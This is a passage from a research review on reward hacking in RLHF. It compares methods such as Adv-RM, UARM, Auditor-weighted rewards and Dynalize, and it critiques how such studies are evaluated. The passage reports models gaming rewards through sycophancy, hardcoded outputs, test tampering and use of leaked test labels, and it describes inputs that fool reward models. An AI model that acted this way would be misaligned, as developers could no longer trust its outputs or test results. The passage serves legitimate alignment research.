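### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

A developer can also make the policy learn less from uncertain rewards instead of lowering them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, a method of this kind for GRPO, which scores a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. UARM trains a reward model to predict a range of plausible scores. It then uses conformal prediction to adjust the ranges until they contain the true score for a chosen share of held-out examples, such as 90%.

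GRPO's usual training signal is a response's distance from the group average, divided by the standard deviation. UARM estimates how much of the group's variance reflects real differences in quality, S, and how much noise, Nᵢ, affects response i. It replaces the usual signal with

S / (S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − average) / √S.

A response with a wide range has a large Nᵢ, so it has little effect on training. In one example, a group of four answers has an average score of 9, including a concise answer that scores 8 and a padded one that scores 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise answer a signal of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the padded answer's range is wide enough, its signal falls almost to zero. But the formula still uses the plain average of 9, so training still discourages the concise answer.

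Pan and colleagues' experiments measured only how well UARM predicts scores, although they say it reduces reward hacking. For each method, they took the half of the test examples it was most certain about and measured how much of the variance in scores its predictions explained. On the UltraFeedback data, this was 79.4% for UARM, 63.2% for an ensemble and 77.0% for the best alternative. Developers most need UARM's ranges when a policy moves far from the calibration data, but Pan and colleagues warn that the ranges may become unreliable then. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

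*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) likewise trains a single model to predict a distribution of rewards, using only preference comparisons. Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula could use this distribution directly, since it requires a spread of possible rewards but not an ensemble.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents when uncertain rewards are discounted. That figure comes from grid worlds, small environments in which an agent moves from square to square. Other tests used simulated robots, and none used a language model. The method reduces a reward when simulated annotators disagree about it or when an ensemble of value-predicting networks does, so it still uses an ensemble. It also assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high. In *Helping or Herding?*, every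 member of an ensemble rewarded some of the same hacks, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for language models.

### When a conservative start went with more hacking

Developers can also make the policy conservative before reinforcement learning begins. A policy that has stayed close to its reference model should produce responses that the reward model can score reliably, and so should have fewer chances to exploit it, but *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite.

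They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization, using KL coefficients of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each policy by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They measured hacking by dividing the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the amount by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy during training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively, so hacking was greatest when the initial policy was the most conservative, with a KL coefficient of 2.38.

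Three settings are too few to establish a trend, because the totals would come out in increasing order one time in six even if the coefficient had no effect. The reinforcement learning phase also had a KL penalty proportional to the original coefficient, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies. The total leaves out most of training, when the proxy reward was below the accuracy relative to their starting values, which is not hacking. The measure is also unstable. In the least conservative run, the difference between relative proxy reward and relative accuracy reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.

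Sahoo and colleagues' measurements do not support their suggestion that conservative training reduces the entropy (variety) of a policy's output and that this pushes its responses into regions where the reward models are unreliable. Entropy was almost the same in all three policies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and rose slightly during reinforcement learning in the most conservative one. That policy's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than the others'. The appendix derives that entropy does not fall as the coefficient rises, which contradicts the proposition it is supposed to prove.

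Disagreement among the three reward models increased with the coefficient, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the policies trained on the average of the three scores, with no deduction for disagreement, so the experiment does not test whether a conservative reward would also have backfired.

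## Adversarially trained reward models and the Adv-RM experiments

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward of every response whose score is uncertain, including good ones. A developer could instead search for responses that fool the reward model and retrain it to score them lower. This is the closest counterpart of a strategy-aware rule, which a classifier's designer fits to the features that subjects present after they respond to the rule. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, train a second language model to find such responses. They do not cite strategic classification, but their method, Adv-RM, also provokes a response and then refits the rule.

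Pessimistic reward fine-tuning also trains against high-scoring responses, but it lowers the score of the highest-scoring response whether or not that response is good, whereas Adv-RM first looks for evidence that the response is bad.

### How the adversary works

The evidence comes from a second reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the target, the model that the developer wants to make more robust, and R₂ the score from the other model. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary starts as an ordinary language model and learns, by reinforcement learning, to maximize

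- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T(x)
- R₁ − C otherwise.

T(x) is the average score the target model gives to ordinary responses to prompt x, and the constant C makes scoring below T(x) worse than reaching it. Bukharin and colleagues set λ to 8, 10 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts far more than a high score from the target. The scores below are invented and use λ = 10 and T(x) = 0.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | Adversary's reward |
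|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 4 | 2 | 2 | −16 |
| Gibberish | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Hack that fools both models | 5 | 5 | 0 | −45 |

If both models had equal weight, the adversary would get a higher reward for the excellent answer than for the gibberish, although the models disagree only about how excellent the answer is. With the heavier weight on R₂, the gibberish gets the higher reward. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the models equal weight, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold T(x), it fell to zero, presumably because the adversary then wrote responses that both models scored low.

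A filter then keeps a response only if the target scores it above T(x) and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. Each response that passes becomes the rejected response in a new comparison, and an ordinary response with an above-average target score becomes the preferred one. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs, none labeled by hand, to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and then attack that model. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded.

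### What the attacks found

In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the target reward models had 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as a strict success if the target rated the response above average while the gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. With four attempts per prompt, Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt, while an older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded on none.

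Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading released reward models and asked four people to judge 50 pairs for each method. The judges agreed that the adversary's response was worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation. An attack that worked on one model rarely worked on another.

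The success rate matters because Adv-RM labels its own training data. At 79%, about a fifth of the added pairs would have a wrong or doubtful label.

Language models were less reliable judges than people. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses can fool language model judges as well as reward models.

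### Longer training and a slightly higher peak

In the real-data setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and used them to train Llama policies. Two language models and the 70-billion-parameter reward model evaluated the policies on 128 held-out prompts. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model performed best after about 80 steps.

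In the synthetic setting, policies trained with Adv-RM showed little reward hacking and achieved a gold reward at least as high as policies trained with any alternative, including the mean score of an ensemble and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Their peak gold reward during training was only slightly higher than that of policies trained with an ordinary reward model, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop training would gain little from the method.

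Another alternative was RRM, a method from Liu and colleagues that adds comparisons using responses written for other prompts. For each original comparison, it uses the responses from two others, which allows 14 new pairs. Liu and colleagues had trained their policies with direct preference optimization. Bukharin and colleagues found that RRM was also a strong competitor in reinforcement learning, although training with Adv-RM was more stable.

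Bukharin and colleagues also tried RRM's borrowed responses as attacks, but none succeeded because the target model already scored off-topic responses lower. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair changes the reward model with a strength proportional to σ(−m), where m is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. That factor is 0.018 for a pair the model ranks correctly by four points and 0.88 for one it ranks wrongly by two, about 49 times as much. This difference may explain why Adv-RM needs so few examples. RRM and Adv-RM correct different errors, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest using them together.

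In the synthetic setting, adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the adversary's responses because they are too similar.

Adversarial training did not noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy. The score on RewardBench was 83.99 with Adv-RM and 83.29 without it. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on easy ones. The overall gain is weak evidence of a better reward model, because Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoints to keep.

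Adv-RM's main drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary training took 224 A100 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM took 672, because each of its two rounds trains another adversary and another reward model. That total seems to leave out the second reward model that the adversary needs. The extra 448 GPU-hours would be enough to train 14 more reward models of the same size, though a large ensemble would also need more computation while the policy trains.

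### When disagreement indicates low quality

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts quality. They used different random seeds to train two models on gold-labeled comparisons. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the adversary's responses, where disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in that reward.

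This weakens the case for penalizing disagreement everywhere. Early in training, when the policy still writes ordinary responses, such a penalty mostly adds noise to the reward, but it becomes useful once the policy starts to produce strange ones.

The penalty's effect depends on whether it subtracts the standard deviation or the variance. Suppose the scores of two ordinary responses have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 across an ensemble, and those of a hack have a standard deviation of 3. With a coefficient of 0.5, subtracting the standard deviation changes the gap between the ordinary responses by 0.10 points and lowers the hack's score by 1.5. Subtracting the variance changes the gap by only 0.04 and lowers the hack's score by 4.5. Coste and colleagues subtracted the variance, whereas the penalized ensemble that Bukharin and colleagues compared with Adv-RM subtracted the standard deviation.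 A penalty that applied only above a high level of disagreement, like the cutoff in Adv-RM's filter, would change the scores of ordinary responses even less, but Bukharin and colleagues did not test one.

The correlation of −0.70 probably overstates how well disagreement works in general. The target scored the adversarial responses about as high as the ordinary ones, so disagreement was large mainly where the second model gave a low score. The correlation therefore shows that the second model gave bad responses low scores, and the adversary had trained to write responses of just that kind. The correlation of −0.05 may be too close to zero, because two models give a very rough estimate of disagreement. If scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from two models has a relative error of 141%, twice the error with five models.

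### The adversary is not the policy

A policy's best response is the one with the highest R₁ after the KL penalty, regardless of R₂. In the table of invented scores, the policy would rank the hack that fools both models first, the excellent answer second and the gibberish last. The adversary would rank them in the reverse order.

The adversary therefore learns to avoid errors that the reward models share. If both models overrate long answers or lists, as every member of some ensembles did in *Helping or Herding?*, the second model's high score counts heavily against such a response, so the response never enters the new training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

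In the Adv-RM experiments, a policy trained on the target reward model's score for three times the best number of steps mostly wrote good responses with quirks such as excessive formatting. Only 1.3% of its attacks on the test prompts were strict successes. The adversary, by contrast, wrote text that people could easily recognize as bad.

Even so, Adv-RM delayed reward hacking. Geary and colleagues found that training classifiers on badly predicted responses was often worse than ignoring gaming. A bad prediction does less damage in Adv-RM because the method keeps the original comparisons and adds 1,000 pairs, while strategic training replaces every example with its predicted response.

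### An adversary that seeks reward

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use an adversary whose goal is closer to a real policy's. They call it the Hacker, and it maximizes

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y) − β · KL( Hacker ‖ reference policy ).

A is the Auditor classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker is thus optimized to get a high reward while avoiding detection. The reward model R stays fixed, and the Auditor takes R's internal features as input and is trained on the Hacker's latest attempts.

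The Auditor's examples of good responses are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected response in an unusual direction, compared with how the preferred response differs from the rejected one. This method doesn't need a second reward model.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward R · A^γ. The Auditor's average estimate, A, was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The method follows both classifier prescriptions, since it learns from provoked responses and then, in effect, raises the threshold for responses that resemble them. The formula works only for positive rewards. Multiplying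 a score of −2 by 0.04 gives −0.08, so the penalty would raise the response's reward. A developer may therefore have to shift the scores first.

The tests covered three known hacks. The table shows two of them for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: sycophancy, which means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming, which means hardcoding outputs or tampering with tests.

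| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out coding tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's estimate | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

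Retraining on the Hacker's responses reduced both hacks more than Adv-RM did, as one would expect if a reward-seeking adversary finds more relevant errors. It also reduced helpfulness somewhat. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. Giving Adv-RM a second reward model without those biases would test this explanation directly.

The Auditor helped more than the retraining did. But each main test used the same kind of hack that the Hacker and Auditor had trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when the Auditor trained on code gaming and was tested on either of the other two, or the reverse, so a developer can't assume that it will recognize a type of hack the Hacker never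 tried.

### Other ways to label the responses

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, label each response as good or bad according to which model wrote it. Their method, REFORM, uses one policy aligned with human preferences, which should write good responses, and another trained on the same preferences reversed, which should write bad ones. At each step, REFORM chooses among the policy's most likely next tokens, steering the aligned policy's responses toward a low reward and the reversed policy's toward a high one. It adds a response to the training data with its label if a supposedly good response scores below the rejected one in the original comparison, or a supposedly bad response scores above the preferred one.

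In principle, this can expose an error shared by every available reward model, because detecting it doesn't require a second reward model. The labels depend on the policies instead, and steering can degrade the text. One response that REFORM labeled as good was a refusal full of misspellings and random capitals. It was still safer than the harmful answer labeled as worse, but such pairs may also train the reward model not to penalize garbled text.

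REFORM modifies only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. On Anthropic's data, this enlarged the training set from 42,537 comparisons to 46,790, whereas RRM used 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang then added padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters to test responses. REFORM's accuracy fell less on average than that of RRM or an ordinary reward model, though REFORM did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered responses, REFORM's accuracy was 62.7% and the ordinary model's was 63.3%. On a second data set, the figures were 67.0% and 68.8%. With 512 test examples per data set, differences this small could be due to chance.

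The reward model had to be retrained from scratch. On the second data set, fine-tuning the existing model on the new examples alone lowered its accuracy to 51.5%, close to chance. Policies trained with REFORM wrote somewhat less harmful responses, but the PPO runs used early stopping, so they do not show whether the method delays overoptimization.

Labels are easier to obtain when a program can check the answer. *Cooper* (2025) uses rules that identify correct answers with high precision, and updates the reward model as the policy trains. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a reward model that scores each step of a solution. A generator learns to write faulty reasoning that fools the reward model, which learns to detect it. Across several mathematical benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of the model solving the problems by 3.4 percentage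 points over the best alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar tasks.

### Protection against one attack

A reward model trained against one kind of attack may still be open to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this for reward models and for models that rank search results. They changed characters or swapped words in rejected responses, up to 512 times, until the reward model scored them above the preferred response. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses and checked whether the score rose.

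Protection often transferred poorly between editing and insertion attacks, although training against insertion also made reward models harder to fool by editing. Combining four training methods worked best overall, cutting the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and that of inserted sentences from 2.3% to 0.03%. Word swaps suggested by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time, but needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test Adv-RM against standard attacks of this kind.

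The combined method also helped in reinforcement learning. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a language model judge preferred the resulting 8-billion-parameter policy in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy from an ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With a coefficient of 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The combined method's policies also stayed closer to the reference policy. A more strongly trained reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one but still led to a better policy, so held-out loss would have been a poor guide for choosing between the two reward models.

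*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model without retraining. The score is again a weighted sum of features, φ · e(x, y). If v is a unit vector along which hacked responses differ from good ones, replacing φ with φ − (φ · v)v makes the score ignore that direction. *HARVE* removes several such directions at once. On 1,203 pairs of good and hacked responses, *HARVE* did better than fine-tuning across eight reward models. But the edited score also ignores any real quality that lies along a removed direction, and testing on fixed pairs can't show which errors a policy would exploit after the edit.

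### New hacks after retraining

Adv-RM holds the adversary's responses fixed while it refits the reward model, and then trains a new adversary. Geary and colleagues note that this alternation can lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. A Stackelberg leader does better by anticipating the responses. The employer who kept retraining her cutoff didn't anticipate them, so she stopped at 65 instead of 70. Adv-RM stops when its adversary fails, but a policy that seeks only reward might still succeed.

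Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested one round of retraining a reward model on hacks from a real policy. The policy wrote replies to people seeking mental health support, and a language model listed behaviors that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions in one reply. The researchers then built about 15,000 comparisons in which a reply with at least one of these behaviors lost to a reply with none, and trained a new reward model on these and the 30,000 original comparisons.

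The policy hacked the new reward model as well. The policy's score on an outside counseling benchmark rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one. The training data may have contributed, because Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies partly for their high scores from the old reward model, so the new one could inherit any error that was not yet on the list.

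The paper's own method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and changes the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and may add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match subtracts half a point. On the counseling benchmark, training on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged this benchmark, but a judge model from another developer gave a larger final gap, 4.06 against 3.54. In creative writing, the final scores were 60.5 with Dynalize and 54.8 without it. Without the penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

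Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared errors if they keep adapting to each other without outside preferences to anchor the updates. Dynalize similarly depends on its language model to identify undesirable behavior, and it can penalize a behavior only after it has appeared in several of the policy's responses.

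## How far the reported reductions can be compared

Dynalize raised scores on a counseling benchmark, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) produced summaries that more often beat human-written ones, and caution preserved accuracy on math problems. These gains have no common scale, so we can't use the published figures to tell which method works best. Even experiments on the same task differ in who judged the responses, how strongly the policy was optimized and what counted as success.

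The table compares seven of the main designs. Its fourth column gives the largest policy or reward model of known size, excluding judges.

| Study | Judge | Optimizer | Largest model | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, ensembles | Gold model that labeled the training data | Best-of-12,500, reinforcement learning | 1.4 billion (policy) | Final gold reward, and whether it fell |
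| *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles | Reward model trained on the same data, prompted PaLM 2 | Best-of-64, reinforcement learning | 3 billion (reward model) | Reward and win rate of finished policies |
| Ramé and colleagues, weight averaging | Larger reward model, PaLM model that labeled the data | Best-of-1,000, reinforcement learning | PaLM, size undisclosed | Height and timing of the peak, win rate |
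| Zhang and colleagues, AdvPO | Gold model, GPT-4 with people for unclear cases | Reinforcement learning | 7 billion (reward model) | Gold reward, wins and losses |
| Yu and colleagues, caution | Correct answers | Best-of-512 | 3 billion (policy) | Accuracy lost after the best n |
| Xu and colleagues, PET | Prompted Qwen model | Best-of-128, reinforcement learning | 1 billion (policy) | Win rate against human-written summaries |
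| Bukharin and colleagues, Adv-RM | Larger reward model, two language models | Reinforcement learning | 8 billion (reward model) | Steps before the policy falls below its starting point |

### What a judge can miss

A gold model can easily score every response, but it reveals only the proxy errors that it doesn't share. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality, an error that the gold model also makes, and an error that only the proxy makes. If the three parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, selecting responses that score one point higher on the proxy raises true quality by a third of a point on average. The gold score rises by two thirds of a point, because it includes the shared error. A researcher comparing the two scores would therefore conclude that a third of the apparent gain was false, when in fact two thirds of it was. If further optimization lowered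 true quality but increased the shared error, the gold score could keep rising.

An evaluator can share a reward model's errors if both were trained on the same comparisons or the same pretraining data. *Helping or Herding?* reports that PaLM 2 detected a decline missed by a judge trained on the reward models' own comparisons. It adds that an evaluator trained on separate comparisons may still understate reward hacking if it shares the reward model's pretraining data.

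Whether the gold reward declines at all can depend on which gold model a study uses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward hardly fell when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels had been flipped.

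Evaluators from different model families can also disagree about which responses are better. Afrin and Shihab compared two and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one tended to rank highly what the other ranked low. In principle, a researcher can use two imperfect judges to correct for each other's noise. If η is one judge's error, with variance τ², and e is the ensemble's error, then measuring the ensemble against that judge gives a variance of

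Var(e − η) = Var(e) + τ²,

which overstates the ensemble's error. If a second judge's error η′ is independent of both e and η, the covariance Cov(e − η, e − η′) equals Var(e), and the judges' noise drops out. But this takes a lot of data. When Afrin and Shihab tried to derive a guarantee from 80 pairs of math answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017 and the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

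The design of some evaluations favors one method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences. To save money, the paper compares InfoRM with its rivals by looking for outliers in InfoRM's own internal representation, which would miss any hack that does not appear there as an outlier.

Human judges avoid these problems, but their judgments are expensive, so studies collect few of them. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

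### Slow training can look like a cure

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling, so a reward model that shows no decline under best-of-64 may still fail under stronger optimization. KL divergences aren't fully comparable between optimizers either. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution only by selecting for a higher score, while reinforcement learning can also change wording that doesn't affect the score.

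Researchers also trace the curve in different ways. Coste and colleagues recorded reward and KL divergence as each run progressed. *Helping or Herding?* trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL coefficient and plotted only the finished policies. It objects to reading values along a run because a half-trained policy may not be the best one available at that divergence.

Plotting reward against training steps can be more misleading. Gao and colleagues' formula for gold reward in reinforcement learning is d · (a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the divergence reaches 20 nats and falls to 0.79 by 100 nats. Suppose a policy follows this curve with either an ordinary or a modified reward model, but moves one nat every 10 steps with the ordinary one and one nat every 50 steps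 with the modified one. After 1,000 steps, the ordinary run has dropped to 0.79 and the modified run is at its peak. If the researchers stop there, the modified reward model seems to have prevented overoptimization, but by step 5,000 its gold reward would also be 0.79. A plot against KL divergence would show both runs on the same curve.

A delay is still useful to a developer who always trains for 1,000 steps, but it isn't evidence that the reward model has fewer errors to exploit.

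### Peaks, declines and baselines

A developer who can measure true quality frequently will stop training at its peak, so the height of the peak matters most to her. A developer who can't will care more about how late the decline starts and how steep it is. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward delayed the decline more than it raised the peak.

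The size of an improvement also depends on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. The pessimistic reward of Xu and colleagues beat ordinary PPO by 33.6 percentage points when PPO had no KL penalty, but by only 0.6 points when it had one.

Papers that propose a new method often run older ones with their original settings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, compares its method with ensembles of five reward models and with the average of six, as the original papers recommend. It chooses λ, the weight on the ensemble's variance, from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. These values may not suit a different reward model. Doubling every score doubles the differences between mean scores but quadruples the variance, so the same λ penalizes disagreement twice as heavily relative to those differences. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* also tests its method against several ensembles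 and against RRM, Liu and colleagues' data augmentation method. Such comparisons hold the task and policy fixed, but researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method.

### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Measuring overoptimization directly takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on labeled comparisons. Wen and colleagues tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of optimization. For each pair of proxy and gold models, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. Accuracy on RewardBench data had a rank correlation with this fraction of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies.

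In theory, accuracy could tell a developer everything she needs to know. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and let s be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings s points of gold reward on average. The equations that Wen and colleagues solve numerically simplify to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

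An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 0.5, and 80% to s = 0.65, so two reward models with the same accuracy would be equally good to optimize. Several models in the experiment did not fit this relationship, which suggests that their errors were not just independent noise.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined 14 released reward models on math problems, where correct answers can serve as the true reward. They plotted proxy and true reward up to best-of-1,024 and defined the degree of overoptimization as

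γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve).

They then checked which kinds of accuracy test predicted γ. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that each test explained for two policies, a Mistral model specialized in math and a general Llama model.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% | 1% |
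| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 94% | 80% |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 94% | 84% |

The test in the first row, which follows RewardBench's math section, predicted almost nothing. One likely reason is that solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens and those generated by models 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length without checking the math. Rewriting the correct solution removed much of this difference. Using more wrong solutions made the test harder, because the correct one had to outscore all of them.

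γ can be high even when true reward keeps rising. For example, γ is 1 if true reward always rises at half the rate of the proxy. Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test solely to predict γ. One test explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%.

Most tests in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) require a reward model to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The scores were much less informative about PPO. In tests of 17 reward models on an 8-billion-parameter policy, models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. But PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on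 different prompts.

These results provide little evidence about overoptimization, because Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which leaves out any later decline, and best-of-16 sampling reaches a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats from the original policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other models' responses can mislead, because training uses the policy's responses. But when Wen and colleagues tested on the policy's own responses, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n sampling.

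### Three methods in one independent test

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested weight averaging, InfoRM and RRM in a single setup that included no robust reward model of their own. They biased the preference data so that better responses usually contained an irrelevant keyword. The labels were based on quality, but a reward model could learn to reward the keyword too. Before training, 19% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's responses contained the keyword. The table shows how far PPO raised that share, and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy to the original.

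| Reward model | Highest share with the keyword | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

Weight averaging ranked best on win rate but worst on keyword use. The theory of Ramé and colleagues predicts the keyword result, since averaging preserves a feature that every run learns. RRM and InfoRM limited keyword use but lost much of the quality improvement. With best-of-16 sampling, the three methods were almost indistinguishable, so the difference would not have been visible in a study that used only this optimizer.

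The test shows how the methods handle one planted bias, not how much they reduce overoptimization in general. GPT-4.1 also labeled the training data, and the keyword appeared with better answers by design, so there was no reason to expect the win rate to fall as the keyword spread. Hahm and colleagues did not test pessimistic ensembles, AdvPO or Adv-RM.

Afrin and Shihab compare six ways to use the same five evaluators, including the mean, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty. With best-of-32 sampling, the six methods chose a correct answer on 7.5% to 10.8% of 120 math problems, and none of the others differed detectably from the mean. The test could have missed a real difference, because the 360-million-parameter model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

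### Larger models, unit tests and rubrics

The reward models and policies with known sizes in the first table have at most 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind used weight averaging for larger Gemma 3 models, but its separate effect is unknown. Extrapolating from the small experiments is difficult because larger reward models make fewer exploitable errors, as Gao and colleagues found, but more capable policies may find errors that small ones do not.

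Many developers now train models on math and coding tasks with rewards from answer checkers or unit tests. Wang and colleagues describe these rewards as imperfect proxies too, since they don't measure how a model reached its answer, and a coding agent may be able to rewrite the tests. The remedies for learned reward models don't transfer directly. Five copies of a test suite always give the same result, so there is no disagreement to penalize, and averaging their results changes nothing.

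*SpecBench* (2026) measures this problem by giving coding agents some tests and holding back others, which serve as the gold reward. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on them than on the visible ones.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-duplicates that leak information between data sets. Automatic judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate ranged from 82.5% on one type of task to 16.3% on another where the data contained nothing to learn. On that type, agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models, but under the judges' instructions this counted as hacking only if the final solution exploited the leak. A definition that always counted it would have given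 a higher rate. Instructing agents to produce valid solutions did not reliably reduce hacking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 percentage points more often with the instruction.

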